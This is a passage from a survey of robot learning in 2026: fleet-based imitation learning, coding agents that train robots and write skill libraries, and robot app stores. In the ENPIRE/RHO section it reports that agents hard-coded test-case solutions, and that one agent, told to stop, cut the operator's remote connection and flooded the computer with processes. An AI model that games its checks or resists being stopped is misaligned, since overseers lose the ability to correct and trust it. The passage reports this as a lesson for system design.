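Corrections become harder to supply as a fleet grows, because someone has to watch each robot closely enough to take over in time. *Learning from Fleet Experience* gives some evidence of this. When people corrected fleets of 4, 8 and 16 phone-packing robots, the resulting policies succeeded in 32.5%, 65% and 67.5% of trials. On a stool-assembly task, success dropped from 80% with 8 robots to 63% with 16. The researchers suspect that people couldn't monitor so many robots, though the recorded data also changed in other ways.

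Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the company Infinigence AI presented an alternative, Collective Experience Learning, in October 2026. People still demonstrate the task and correct the robots for a while, but then the robots work without human control. The policy learns to imitate the robots' successful attempts, and their failures determine which parts of those attempts it practises most.

Successful episodes go into the common buffer, and older ones gradually drop out. The policy never imitates a failed episode. The computer uses only a clip of up to three seconds (90 frames) from it as a search query. The clip stops a third of a second before the end of the recording, because the last frames may show what the robot did after the task had failed.

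To compare moments from different episodes, the computer turns each frame into a list of numbers that combines features of the three camera images with the positions of the robot's joints. It scales the two parts separately so that neither dominates. The part of the network that extracts the image features stays frozen so that lists from old and new recordings remain comparable.

The computer then searches the stored successes for the stretch most like the query. Robots don't all move at the same speed, so it uses a form of dynamic time warping, a way of aligning two sequences by stretching one of them. Let d(i, j) be the distance between frame i of the query and frame j of the success. The lowest total distance for matching the query up to frame i, with that frame placed at j, is

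D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min{D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j−2)},

with D(1, j) = d(1, j). Each step forward in the query therefore moves one or two frames forward in the success. A match can begin anywhere in the success at no extra cost.

For a small example, suppose one number describes each frame: the height of the phone box's lid above the box, in centimetres. Just before its lid toppled, a robot recorded heights of 6, 4 and 2. Another robot closed its box successfully and recorded 9, 6, 5, 4 and 1. The distance between two frames is the difference in height, and the formula gives these totals:

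| Query frame | Success frame 1 (9 cm) | Frame 2 (6 cm) | Frame 3 (5 cm) | Frame 4 (4 cm) | Frame 5 (1 cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (6 cm) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 (4 cm) | – | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 (2 cm) | – | – | 8 | 3 | 1 |

The dashes mark positions with too few frames before them to match the earlier query frames. As an example of how the totals are calculated, the one under frame 4 in the second row is 0 + min(1, 0) = 0. The lowest total in the last row is 1, under frame 5. Tracing back the choices that led to it gives frames 2, 4 and 5 of the success, with heights of 6, 4 and 1. The match skips frame 3 because the successful robot lowered its lid more slowly at that point. Dividing the total by the number of query frames, three, gives an average distance of a third of a centimetre, which lets the computer rank this success against others.

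It keeps the ten best matches, at most one from each successful episode, and adds a second of recording before and after each. Training then samples these stretches more often. Every short sequence of actions in the buffer has a weight w, and each search changes it to

w_new = 0.88 · w_old + overlap,

where the overlap is the share of the sequence that lies inside a matched stretch. A new sequence starts with a weight of 0.5. If it lies entirely inside one match, its weight rises to 1.44, while the weight of a sequence with no match falls to 0.44. The policy will then practise the first about 3.3 times as often. The factor 0.88 makes old matches fade, so the emphasis moves on when the robots stop making a particular mistake.

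This helps with the problem that successful episodes mostly cover what a policy can already do. A successful phone-packing episode contains every stage of the job, so plain imitation gives as much weight to picking up the manual as to closing the lid, which is harder. The researchers analyzed a simplified task with several independent stages, where stage k has a failure rate φ_k. Overall success is the product of the terms (1 − φ_k), and for a very small update, the benefit of a successful example from stage k is proportional to φ_k². An example from a stage that fails 20% of the time therefore has 100 times the benefit of one from a stage that fails 2% of the time. Real stages affect one another, so the analysis explains why the method might work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

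### Keeping 96 robots running

The largest fleet packed phones from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch, and completed 9,834 episodes. Six cloud servers with 48 graphics processors trained the policy and ran it, sending each robot about a second's worth of actions at a time.

In a fleet of this size something is nearly always broken. During the run, 22 of the 96 robots had 30 faults, including lost network connections, full memory and joint problems. Counting faults that began together as one event, a new one occurred every 22 minutes on average. If the whole system had to restart each time, the share of time left for collecting episodes would be

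1 / (1 + N · λ · t),

where N is the number of robots, λ is the rate of fault events per robot and t is the length of a restart. With 96 robots, 0.0288 events per robot-hour and five-minute restarts, that comes to 81%. With 1,024 robots it would be 29%.

The researchers' system restarts only the affected robot's software, while the other robots continue working. Faults then take up 1.3% of the fleet's total time, and that share shouldn't grow with the fleet as long as each robot breaks down equally often. An action calculated before the fault might arrive after the restart and move the arm according to an outdated picture. Each message therefore identifies the program that requested it, and a restarted robot discards replies to requests from its previous program.

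Waiting for slow robots would have slowed data collection even more than full restarts. The researchers replayed the day's timings as if every update had to wait for one episode from each robot still working, and found that the fleet would have collected only a third as many episodes. Even without faults, a typical episode took 0.6 minutes on some robots and 4.2 on others, partly because failed attempts can end early. Some robots succeeded in most of their episodes and others failed in most of theirs, so successes on some robots could help with many failures on others.

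### Results on robots that had not taken part

The researchers tested the robots on five tasks: packing a phone, arranging flowers in a vase, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a charger and then unplugging and putting away a phone, and assembling a stool with a screwdriver. Each policy had 120 trials per task, 60 on each of two held-out robots of the same model, the AgiBot G2. The robots worked alone, and skipping a step or doing the steps out of order counted as failure. Six people also did 20 trials of each task by steering the robots.

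| Task | After demonstrations | After human corrections | After fleet learning | Robots in the fleet | People steering the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 16 | 90.8% |
| T-shirt | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 16 | 82.5% |
| Charger | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 16 | 71.7% |
| Stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 32 | 83.3% |
| Phone packing | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 96 | 75.0% |
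| Average | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% | | 80.7% |

Human corrections raised average success by almost 45 points, and fleet learning raised it by 16. But fleet learning had less room for improvement, and it removed 86% of the remaining failures. For phone packing, failures in 120 trials fell from 25 to 2. The gain on flowers was one extra success, which is too small to show an improvement.

All the policies started from human demonstrations, and for phone packing the second stage used 978 episodes with human corrections. The robots then found better ways to combine and repeat what people had taught them, and became much more reliable than their teachers.

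The fleet had to be large enough. On phone packing, each robot worked for the same length of time in every test:

| Robots in the fleet | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success after fleet learning | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

All these fleets started with the policy that succeeded 79.2% of the time, so those with four or eight robots ended up worse than they began. The smallest fleet on every other task also got worse. The charger policy fell from 60% to 40% with two robots, and the stool policy fell from 81.7% to 75% with eight. On flowers and T-shirts, the drop was only two or three successes in 120 trials, which could easily be chance.

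The researchers think small fleets collected too few varied successes. If no robot has recovered from a crooked lid, a search for that situation returns something else, and the policy practises the wrong thing. This would also explain why the method needs a decent starting policy. From 4 robots to 64, each doubling of the fleet cut failures by a little over 40% on average. The last increase, from 64 to 96, added four successes in 120 trials and may be partly luck.

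### What made the difference

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed or changed them one at a time with 16 robots packing phones. The complete method reached 86.7%. Without the search for similar moments, the policy imitated all successes equally and reached 64.2%, which is 15 points below the starting policy, though the result might differ with another number of robots.

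Leaving out the extra second on each side of a match reduced success even more, to 57.5%. The match is the moment that resembles the failure, but the robot also has to learn how to reach that moment properly and what to do next.

The timing of updates also affected the success rate. Sending new weights to the robots every 500 training steps worked better than every 100 steps (75%) or every 1,500 (80%). Very frequent updates leave little experience from any one version of the policy, while infrequent ones keep the robots working with an outdated version. Lowering the fading factor from 0.88 to 0.8 reduced success to 70.8%, and raising it to 0.95 reduced success to 82.5%. The study reports only one result per setting, so part of these differences may come from variation between training runs. If the differences are real, the method needs careful tuning.

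The researchers also compared it with RECAP and RLT, starting from the same policies. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) introduced RLT, which leaves the large VLA unchanged and trains a small network on a single robot to adjust the actions the VLA proposes. The small network is quick to train because it receives a compressed summary of what the VLA extracts from the images. In the original study, which used a different VLA, RLT raised success on a difficult screw-insertion task from 20% to 65%.

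Averaged over the five tasks, RLT reached 85% and RECAP 85.8%, compared with 97.3% for Collective Experience Learning. But RLT and RECAP learned from far less experience. RLT had only 30 to 100 practice episodes per task, and RECAP got a single round of training, though it is designed for repeated rounds. For phone packing, RECAP had 458 new episodes in addition to the earlier corrected ones, while the 96 robots produced nearly 10,000.

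With only 16 robots, Collective Experience Learning did little better than RLT did with one. It succeeded in 104 of 120 phone-packing trials, while RLT succeeded in 102 after about 40 episodes of practice, with a person controlling the robot about 40% of the time. So human corrections can make a small amount of practice very effective. The fleet method's advantage is that it kept improving when the researchers added robots, without needing more people to steer them.

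### Where the evidence stops

People still had to judge every episode and put the objects back before the next one. At its normal pace, the 96-robot fleet finished 24 episodes a minute, so together the operators had to judge one every two and a half seconds. Outside the lunch break, an average of only 65 robots were moving at any time. Very few of the others were idle because of faults, and most were probably waiting for someone to put their objects back.

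The experiment also can't show whether the improvement came from having more robots or more data. Each robot worked for a fixed time, so 96 robots produced about six times as many episodes as 16. More robots might help in their own right by keeping the policy from relying on one machine's quirks. To test that, the researchers would have to run 16 robots for six times as long and compare the results. *SOP* has the same weakness, as its fleets of one, two and four robots all worked for three hours. In both cases, a larger fleet produced a better policy in the same amount of time. That may be all a company with many robots needs to know, but a company with few can't tell whether running them longer would work as well.

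The robots led the human operators by an average of 16.7 percentage points. *机器人不用人教了，96台“教学相长”把活干成？* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 紫牛新闻, mistakenly gives that figure as the lead on the robots' best task, the charger, where they led by 25.8 points. The article also says that no human teacher guided the robots, which is true only of the last stage of training.

The human operators were steering a robot, which is much harder than packing a phone by hand, and their skill varied widely. On phone packing, two of the six succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, while one succeeded in only 5. Without that person, the human average would rise from 75% to 85%. The policy was still more reliable than the average operator, but its lead over the best ones was small. The study doesn't compare it with a worker packing by hand.

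Collective Experience Learning also trained a separate policy for each task on one model of robot. *SOP* and Wang and colleagues trained one policy for several tasks, but they used smaller fleets and relied on human corrections throughout. Nobody has yet trained one policy for several tasks on a larger fleet without relying on human corrections throughout. Collective Experience Learning's search for similar moments could also be harder with mixed robots, because it compares joint positions, which don't carry over between different arms.

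## 2026: coding agents that train robots and write skill libraries

In Eureka (2023), a language model wrote a simulated robot's reward formulas, but people had written the program that ran the training and scored the results. In 2026, coding agents took over much of that work too. An agent opens the training code, changes it, starts a run, reads the logs and camera images, and tries something else. It saves what it learns as code, settings and written notes, which other agents can use and people can read.

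*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes an early case in which Anthropic's Claude ran more than 70 experiments on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk over rough ground. A person gave brief instructions, such as to tune two training methods. Claude edited the rewards and the terrain, stopped runs that had frozen, and chose the next experiments. It traced the freezing to terrain with boxes and stair-like shapes.

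The robot's average reward rose from about 7 to 116, but Claude was changing the reward formula along the way, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing. Better evidence is that the best policy followed speed commands fairly accurately and stayed up until the time limit in 97% of episodes. A policy trained with the other method also rarely fell, because it stood still, so staying up alone would have been a poor test.

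### Building the test before the training

In June 2026, NVIDIA and two American universities presented ENPIRE, which gave coding agents real robots instead of simulated ones. This required automating the resets and the judging first, so Xiao and colleagues divided the work into two stages, with people taking part only in the first.

One of the tasks was to push a pin into a hole 4 millimetres wide. An agent wrote a test to detect whether the robot had succeeded, tried it on recordings of successes and failures, and revised it. People specified how accurate and fast the test had to be. The finished test combined the pin's alignment in the camera image, the height of the gripper and an estimate of the force. For threading a cable tie, the agent's test checked two camera views, because a miss could look like a success from a single view, and returned a result within 150 milliseconds.

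The agent also wrote the reset routine from existing functions for finding objects, gripping them and planning a path. The routine starts the robot just before the hardest part of the task, for example with the pin already above the hole. This saves practice time, but it means the results for the pin task mainly measure insertion. The setup also limits the arm's movements for safety.

The researchers then freeze all of this. In the second stage, agents can use the test and the reset routine but can't change them, since an agent told to raise its success rate could loosen the test instead. *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with another system. In early runs, agents wrote solutions to particular test cases into the robot's program. When the researchers told one agent to stop, it cut the operator's remote connection and flooded the computer with processes.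 They concluded that written instructions were not enough and put the scoring code where the agents couldn't reach it.

### Eight robots and eight agents

ENPIRE has eight stations, each with two arms, a computer and its own coding agent. In the second stage the agents work without human help. Their instructions are to reach 100% success over 50 consecutive episodes, follow what the other agents are doing, and publish their own changes.

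The agents share their work through Git. Each agent works on its own branch, a separate version of the training code, and can copy a single change from another branch or merge the whole branch into its own. The work shared between stations includes training recipes and results as well as finished policies.

For the pin task, the agents tried imitation learning, reinforcement learning and mixtures of the two. The most useful idea was adding a reinforcement learning term that keeps the policy close to the demonstrations. It raised the team's average best success rate by 10.8 percentage points, while changing the amount of data per training step added 0.9. Engineers already knew both techniques, so the agents' contribution was finding which ones helped here.

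Xiao and colleagues report success rates of up to 99%, but they count an episode as a success if the robot manages the task within a fixed number of retries, which they set at eight. If every try had a separate 40% chance of working, a first try and eight retries would together succeed

1 − 0.6⁹ ≈ 99%

of the time. The robot's tries aren't really separate, because the policy can react to the last failure, and the researchers reasonably argue that recovering from mistakes is a useful ability. But the figure isn't comparable with the single-attempt rates of other systems. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* gives the 99% without mentioning the retries.

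More stations shortened the search. In Push-T, a robot slides a T-shaped block into a marked outline. One agent needed about five hours to reach the top score, while eight agents needed about two, which raised the total from about five robot-hours to 16. For the pins, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

Token use, the amount of text the AI models read and write, rose roughly in proportion to the number of robots up to four agents, then jumped at eight. Agents in larger teams spent more of their time summarising one another's branches, which may explain the jump. If every agent reads every other agent's branch, four agents do 12 reads in total and eight do 56. Each robot also stood idle for a larger share of the time in larger teams.

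The researchers compared three agents on Push-T: OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code running K2.6. All three solved it in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the block's movement varied between trials.

The agents' lessons from the pins also helped with a new task, seating a graphics card in a computer. The agents wrote a summary of how their training recipe had developed, and the researchers deleted the old recordings, logs and network weights. A new group of agents started with only the summary and reached a high success rate.

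*SimEX* (2026) has the agents practise in simulation first, because real trials are slow and untested code can cause collisions. The choice of simulator matters, though. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes HARBOR, in which agents write the reward, the simulated task and the training scripts. On four tasks with real robots, policies trained in three of the simulators succeeded in four to nine out of ten trials. Policies trained in a fourth, where the agents had struggled to find physics settings that gave stable control, succeeded in at most two.

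### How a failed attempt becomes a skill

In ENPIRE, agents mostly exchanged code and results for the task they were working on. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects lessons from many tasks in a permanent skill library. The first version appeared in July 2026, and by October the researchers had added results with newer models.

An ASPIRE agent writes a Python program to control the robot instead of training a neural network. This program is the policy, and it calls ready-made functions for finding objects, choosing grips and planning movements. The AI model's weights never change, so everything that carries over from one task to the next has to be in the library.

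A plain failure message doesn't show whether the camera, the grip or the path caused a program to fail. ASPIRE therefore records an execution trace, a log of every function call with its inputs, its result and the camera images from just before and after. The agent can look up the calls that seem relevant without watching the whole video.

In one simulated task, a mobile robot had to drive to a radio on a table and pick it up, but it never reached the radio. The trace showed that the function for finding the radio had worked, but the navigation function had repeatedly returned a planning error. The agent found that the requested positions were within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge. The path planner rejects positions that close to an obstacle.

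Suppose the radio is 25 centimetres from the front edge of the table and 10 centimetres from the right edge, and the robot is meant to stop 40 centimetres from the radio. If it approaches from the front, it stops 40 − 25 = 15 centimetres from the table, which is too close. If it approaches from the right, it has 40 − 10 = 30 centimetres of space. The agent fixed this by trying several directions around the radio, driving to a position the planner accepted, looking for the radio again and grasping it.

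The library doesn't store the whole radio program. It stores the part that other tasks might need:

| Part of the entry | Content in the radio example |
|---|---|
| Sign of the failure | The planner keeps returning errors near an obstacle |
| When to apply it | The requested positions fall inside the safety margin around the obstacle |
| Repair | Try other directions around the object, then look again and grasp |
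| Code sketch, where useful | A short routine that tests several approach directions |
| Origin | The task, the practice layouts and the test result |

With Claude Opus 4.6, ASPIRE picked up the radio in 88% of test layouts. An earlier coding agent, CaP-Agent0, succeeded in 56%, and a program written by human experts in 36%. The test used only 25 layouts, but the differences are large.

Other libraries also mix text and code. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes skills as folders that contain scripts and a text file called SKILL.md. The file explains when the skill applies, what inputs it needs and how it can end.

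### A second agent has to repeat the success

The agent that wrote a repair may have misunderstood why it worked. ASPIRE therefore gives the proposed entry to a new agent, the verifier, which hasn't seen the original work. The verifier uses the written proposal to attempt the source task in some of the practice layouts, then marks the entry as sound, defective or untested. A coordinating agent then checks that the repair uses only permitted functions, and admits it only if the verifier reproduced the success.

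This check can catch an entry that leaves out a necessary detail. But the verifier repeats the task the skill came from, so it doesn't test whether the "when to apply it" part is right for other tasks.

In *HexaShell* (2026), an agent reads records of earlier runs and drafts about a page of guidance per task, covering the steps that worked, measured values such as grip heights, and common failures. A person still reviews every draft. Only three of the 205 skills contain code, so reviewers mostly read instructions.

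### Searching beyond the first idea

An agent that keeps repairing one program can get stuck with a bad approach. In ASPIRE's evolutionary search, the agent writes several different programs each round, runs them all, and uses the three best so far and their failure traces to write the next batch. The search stops when a program does well enough in the practice layouts or the rounds run out.

In one simulated task, pushing a plate to a stove, Opus 4.6's success rate rose from 0% to 80% after one round. In another, putting a bowl on a plate, the best programs from successive rounds succeeded in 62%, 60%, 60%, 18% and 86% of the test layouts. The search chooses programs by their results in a small set of practice layouts, so a program that happens to suit those layouts can be chosen and then do badly in others.

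The main test was LIBERO-Pro, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with moved objects or changed instructions. Programs that Opus 4.6 wrote without running them succeeded in 14% of trials. Debugging with traces raised this to 62%, and evolutionary search raised it to 72%. The gain from 14% to 62% is over no debugging, so it doesn't show how much better detailed traces are than a simple "failed" message.

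CaP-Agent0 reached 18% on these tasks, and π0.5, a VLA, reached 13%. ASPIRE had an advantage in this comparison because it had practised each altered task in 15 other layouts.

### What the library added

To measure the library's own effect, Lu and colleagues had Opus 4.6 write programs for longer tasks it had not practised. It got one program per task, with no debugging or retries. They repeated this with libraries built from different numbers of shorter tasks:

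| Practice tasks behind the library | 0 | 25 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success on the new tasks | 4.7% | 13.7% | 21.5% | 30.5% |

CaP-Agent0 scored about 4% even though it could retry. ASPIRE with an empty library did hardly better, so most of its lead came from the stored skills.

The benefit was very uneven. With the full library, all the success came from three of the ten tasks when objects were moved, and the other seven stayed at zero. Putting a bowl in a drawer and putting a mug in a microwave failed with every library in both versions of the test. A skill library can evidently supply a missing step, but a long task still fails if one step goes wrong.

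The library can also help with tasks the agent attempted before the library was complete. Claude Opus 5 retried five of its weakest long tasks with the finished library and improved on four. Its success rate at putting a bottle in a drawer and closing the drawer rose from 0% to 72%. However, Opus 5 also got more time to debug, so the gains can't all be attributed to the library.

### From simulation to a real robot

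The researchers next tried skills from a simulated Franka arm on a real two-armed YAM robot. The robot had different joints, cameras and control functions, so it couldn't run the old programs. GPT-5.5 read the relevant skill, wrote new programs and debugged them on the robot. For comparison, GPT-5.5 also did each task without the skill.

| Task | Success without the skill | Success with it | Tokens without, in millions | Tokens with, in millions |
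|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 8.65 | 5.11 |
| Lift a soda can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 61.94 | 6.58 |
| Open and push a drawer | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 334.92 | 81.67 |

The skills saved a lot of debugging. With the skill for the can task, GPT-5.5 needed about a ninth as many tokens to reach its first success, and it never succeeded on the drawer task without the skill. NVIDIA's *Auto Discover /skills for Robots* explains that the success rates come from repeated trials of the program that first worked, so they don't show how much the result would vary if GPT-5.5 wrote the program again. The researchers chose a suitable skill for each task, so the experiment didn't test how well the right skill could be found in a large library.

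In this case, one machine's experience did help another with a different body. The experience was passed on as text, as with Intention-Aligned Imitation Learning, and the receiving agent worked out the movements. But GPT-5.5 could test and correct its program on the robot, which helps with details that a written intention doesn't specify.

ASPIRE can also learn on a real robot. GPT-6 Astra used two soft grippers to work on a scrambled Rubik's Cube over three episodes. It turned the cube to see all its faces, got a list of moves from a standard solving program, and wrote down what it learned about holding the cube and recovering from slips.

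| Episode | Completed turns | Total time | Time per turn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50 min 54 s | 16 min 58 s | Unsolved |
| 2 | 5 | 39 min | 7 min 48 s | Solved |
| 3 | 25 | 77 min 10 s | 3 min 5 s | Solved |

The estimated model cost per turn fell from $16.85 to $2.89, which still makes about $72 for the last solve. These averages probably exaggerate the learning, because they include work that doesn't depend on the number of turns, such as inspecting the cube. If that work took F minutes and each turn took t, the second and third episodes give

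F + 5t = 39
F + 25t = 77.2,

so F is about 29 and t about 1.9. With those values, the average would fall from 7 min 48 s to 3 min 5 s even if GPT-6 Astra had become no faster at turning the cube. The true share of fixed work is unknown, and a test of learning would need scrambles of equal difficulty.

### Stronger models

Lu and colleagues also changed only the AI model and ran ten LIBERO-Pro tasks with moved objects, starting from an empty library and without evolutionary search:

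| Model | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | $18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99% | $12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | $35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | $60 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 78% | $58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | $24 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% | $1 |

Some of the improvement came from new ideas. One task was to put an upright book under a shelf that was too low for the gripper. A person tilts the book and slides it in. Claude Opus 4.6 carried the book above the cabinet and got stuck. Opus 5.5 knocked it over and pushed it under, which worked in 68% of layouts. GPT-6 Astra rolled it flat, dropped it and pushed it, which worked in 22%. After evolutionary search, Opus 5.5 reached 100% and GPT-6 Astra reached 96%.

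With Opus 5.5, ASPIRE averaged 99% over all 80 LIBERO-Pro tasks, which leaves little room to measure further progress on the benchmark. The test of library size used Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show how much old skills help a model that can solve almost every task by debugging. For such a model, old skills might mainly save time and tokens.

### Sharing whole programs and laboratory rules

RHO develops a complete folder of programs instead of a library of short lessons. The folder contains code for interpreting the task, finding objects, gripping them and checking the result. In each round, a coding agent edits several files together and tests them in simulation. RHO keeps versions that do best on at least one test case, even if their average score is poor, because a later version may build on them.

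A finished RHO program runs without any further AI-written corrections. On seven simulated tasks, it succeeded in 70.0% of 700 trials, about the same as the 68.3% for CaP-Agent0, which could consult AI models up to 66 times per trial. RHO instead used GPT-5.5 beforehand, in a 200-round search that cost about $2,800. With only one round, the program succeeded in 30% of trials. The 70.0% average includes one task, fitting a nut, that succeeded only once in 100 trials.

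On LIBERO-Pro, RHO reached 45.0%, below ASPIRE's 72% with Opus 4.6. But RHO had practised only on the original tasks, while ASPIRE had practised on the altered ones, so the scores don't show which method is better. All of RHO's results come from simulation.

People can read a RHO program to see why it accepts or rejects a movement. For example, one program accepts a grip only if the arm can reach both the object and the position it will lift the object to. Such programs can also produce training data for neural networks. In one part of *SEAR* (2026), an agent collects episodes from coded policies, selects which episodes to use, and trains a VLA on them.

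In *WetRobo*, Oikawa, Endo and colleagues (2026) shared know-how between two real biology laboratories. Their kit has a robot arm, basic control code, 15 demonstrations per task and a text file of rules called AGENTS.md. The rules include keeping the gripper level when it handles open containers and checking the camera image before contact. A biologist sets up the equipment and types an instruction such as "Lift the bottle cap." The coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, then writes the program on site.

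The cap task worked in both laboratories, even though the grippers, cameras and lighting differed. In the second one, the agent dealt with the new cameras by making a small test movement along each of three axes and measuring the shift in the image. This gave it a table of numbers J for each camera such that

shift in pixels = J · movement in millimetres.

For instance, if moving the gripper 10 millimetres to the right shifted it by 24 pixels, a remaining gap of 60 pixels meant moving it another 25 millimetres. The agent closed the gripper on nothing three times before it grasped the cap, 49 minutes after starting.

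A VLA trained on 25 demonstrations from the first laboratory succeeded there but failed in the second. The VLA had no chance to adapt, while the agent had most of an hour and used 23 million tokens. The comparison is still useful for a laboratory that has no one to record demonstrations, but each adaptation happened only once. The agent opened an incubator door in the first laboratory, where repeating the task with the finished program took under three and a half minutes, but it never opened one in the second.

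Oikawa and colleagues have added lessons from the second laboratory to the common rules and expect such sharing to make later installations cheaper. They haven't yet tested whether a program from one laboratory speeds up work in the other.

### How good agents are at robot engineering

Most of these projects test agents on a narrow set of jobs, but *RLE-BENCH* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI systems on 51 simulated tasks covering robot control, policy training, perception and mechanical design. GPT-6 Astra came first with 73.4 points out of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 64.0 and Claude Opus 5 with 53.4. The lowest score was 16.3. The scoring method depends on the task, and the scores are not success rates.

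One group of tasks directly tests whether an agent can teach another. An agent practises several kitchen jobs and leaves behind code and a manual. Five new agents, which can't see its other work, then each try a related job it never practised. If the job has n conditions, b of them already met at the start, and the new agent gets as many as m met at once, the score is

(m − b) / (n − b).

If one of five conditions is met at the start and three are met at the best moment, the gain is two out of a possible four, or 50%. GPT-6 Astra averaged 86.2 points, Fable 5.1 74.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna 8.7. The score depends on both the manual and how well the new agents use it.

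The agents were worse at preparing for conditions they couldn't test. When the final test resembled what they could practise, their trained policies scored within 5 points of the practice result. When the final test included disturbances they had never seen, scores fell 19 points short on one set of tasks and 41 on another. In mechanical design, every system produced a mobile base that scored zero for stability at rest with at least one of the three arms it had to carry. The agents usually met the visible requirements, such as having the right parts, but didn't work out when the loaded robot would tip over.

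### What people still supplied

| System | From people | From coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| ENPIRE | Robots, basic training code, recorded successes and failures, feedback on the test and the reset | The test and reset code, training changes, notes for later tasks |
| ASPIRE | Basic robot functions, the tasks and their success checks; for the cube, initial advice, scrambling and resets | Control programs, repairs, skill entries and their verification |
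| RHO | The scoring program and basic robot functions | The complete control program |
| WetRobo | Equipment, initial rules, basic control code, demonstrations, the instruction | Control programs and success checks |

The basic functions limit what an agent can do. If a task needs a kind of sensing or movement that ASPIRE's functions don't offer, the agent has to find a clumsy substitute or people have to extend the functions. RoboEarth's recipes had a similar limit, since a robot needed working code for every step. Coding agents can now write many of those steps, but they still build on functions that people prepared for finding objects and moving the arm.

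### Old skills that nobody rechecks

ASPIRE's verifier tests a skill once, before it enters the library. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) finds that other robot skill libraries also test only once, so a flawed skill stays until something revises it. A correct skill can also become outdated. For example, its grip height may be too low after somebody fits the gripper with longer fingers.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that outdated or misleading library entries can harm performance on individual tasks. In their library-size test, one task was to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket, with changed instructions. Success was 78% with an empty library, 2% with skills from 50 tasks and 70% with skills from 90. Bad advice may have caused the drop, but it may also have been chance, because each result came from a single program. In another test, three runs of Opus 4.6 on the same drawer task succeeded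 in 0%, 100% and 0% of trials. Telling the two causes apart would require testing many programs with each library.

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) tests ways to keep an agent's skill library tidy. The methods delete a skill after five rounds without use, merge a new skill with an old one if their content is similar enough, and turn especially useful skills into rules that the agent always sees. This keeps the library small, but how often a skill is used is a poor guide to whether it is correct. The methods would keep a misleading skill that agents often choose and delete a good one needed only in a rare emergency. To find bad skills, an agent would have to rerun old ones on new tasks, and on a real robot each run takes robot time and a reset.

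## 2024 to 2026: public skill stores and shared training centres

ASPIRE's skill library served a single research project, whose agents wrote and read all the entries. Since 2024, companies have opened stores and websites where outsiders can exchange robot skills. Some hold finished motions for one model of robot, others hold recordings or network weights, and a few rent out access to a policy that stays on the company's servers.

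### One motion's path through UniStore

Unitree, the Chinese company that makes the G1 humanoid, began a public test of its app store in December 2025 and opened it fully in May 2026 under the name UniStore. *China's Unitree Robotics Launches Public Beta Testing of World's First Humanoid Robot* (Liao, 2025) lists the three items available when the test began: a set of comic movements, a twist dance, and a martial arts routine called Bruce Lee.

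The Bruce Lee routine began as motion capture, a recording of how a person's joints move. A robot that simply repeated the recorded angles would probably fall over, because its weight is distributed differently from a person's. Developers therefore usually train a policy in simulation to follow the recording while keeping its balance. A typical reward for each moment is

r = exp(−k · Σ(q_i − q̂_i)²),

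where q_i is the robot's angle at joint i, q̂_i is the recorded angle after conversion to the robot's body, and k sets how strict the comparison is. A perfect match earns 1. With k at 2, ten joints that are each off by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) still earn 0.82, while a single joint that is off by a full radian brings the reward down to 0.14. Unitree describes its own method only as "exclusive dynamics algorithms", so it may differ in the details.

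The developer then has to put the result into an action package. *Unitree Launches Public Beta of Its App Store for G1 Humanoid Robots*, an article by the reseller RoboStore, outlines the steps in Unitree's manual. The developer builds the package from the required parts, creates a store entry, uploads a version and submits it for publication. The public entry shows who made the action and which robots can run it. A G1 owner connects the robot through a phone app and installs the action with one click. The owner can then start it from the same app as the robot's built-in motions.

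When the store launched, it was unclear whether Unitree tested submissions for safety, according to TechRadar's *Now there's a robot app store*. TechEBlog's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot App Store* reports that the store does warn people to stay at least 2 metres away from a robot running the Bruce Lee skill, and cautions about uneven floors for the dances.

The routine supports only the EDU and EDU+ versions of the G1, and UniStore also requires a recent enough version of the robot's system software, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem*. A G1 has between 23 and 43 joint motors, depending on its configuration, as IT之家's *王兴兴：宇树 G1 已累计生产下线约 1-2 万台，是全球最畅销的人形机器人* (2026) reports. Two G1s may therefore need lists of joint angles of different lengths.

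By October 2026 Unitree had built 10,000 to 20,000 G1s, which limits how many robots could use the store. The number of items in the store is harder to establish. eWeek's *Unitree Launches the World's First Robot App Store* (2025) reports 237 applications and more than 1,200 developers within a week of the launch, with 84% of the software for warehouses, factories and services. These figures can't be right for the store at that time, because Liao found three actions there and eWeek's own article describes most of the apps as entertainment.

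### Stores and licences from other companies

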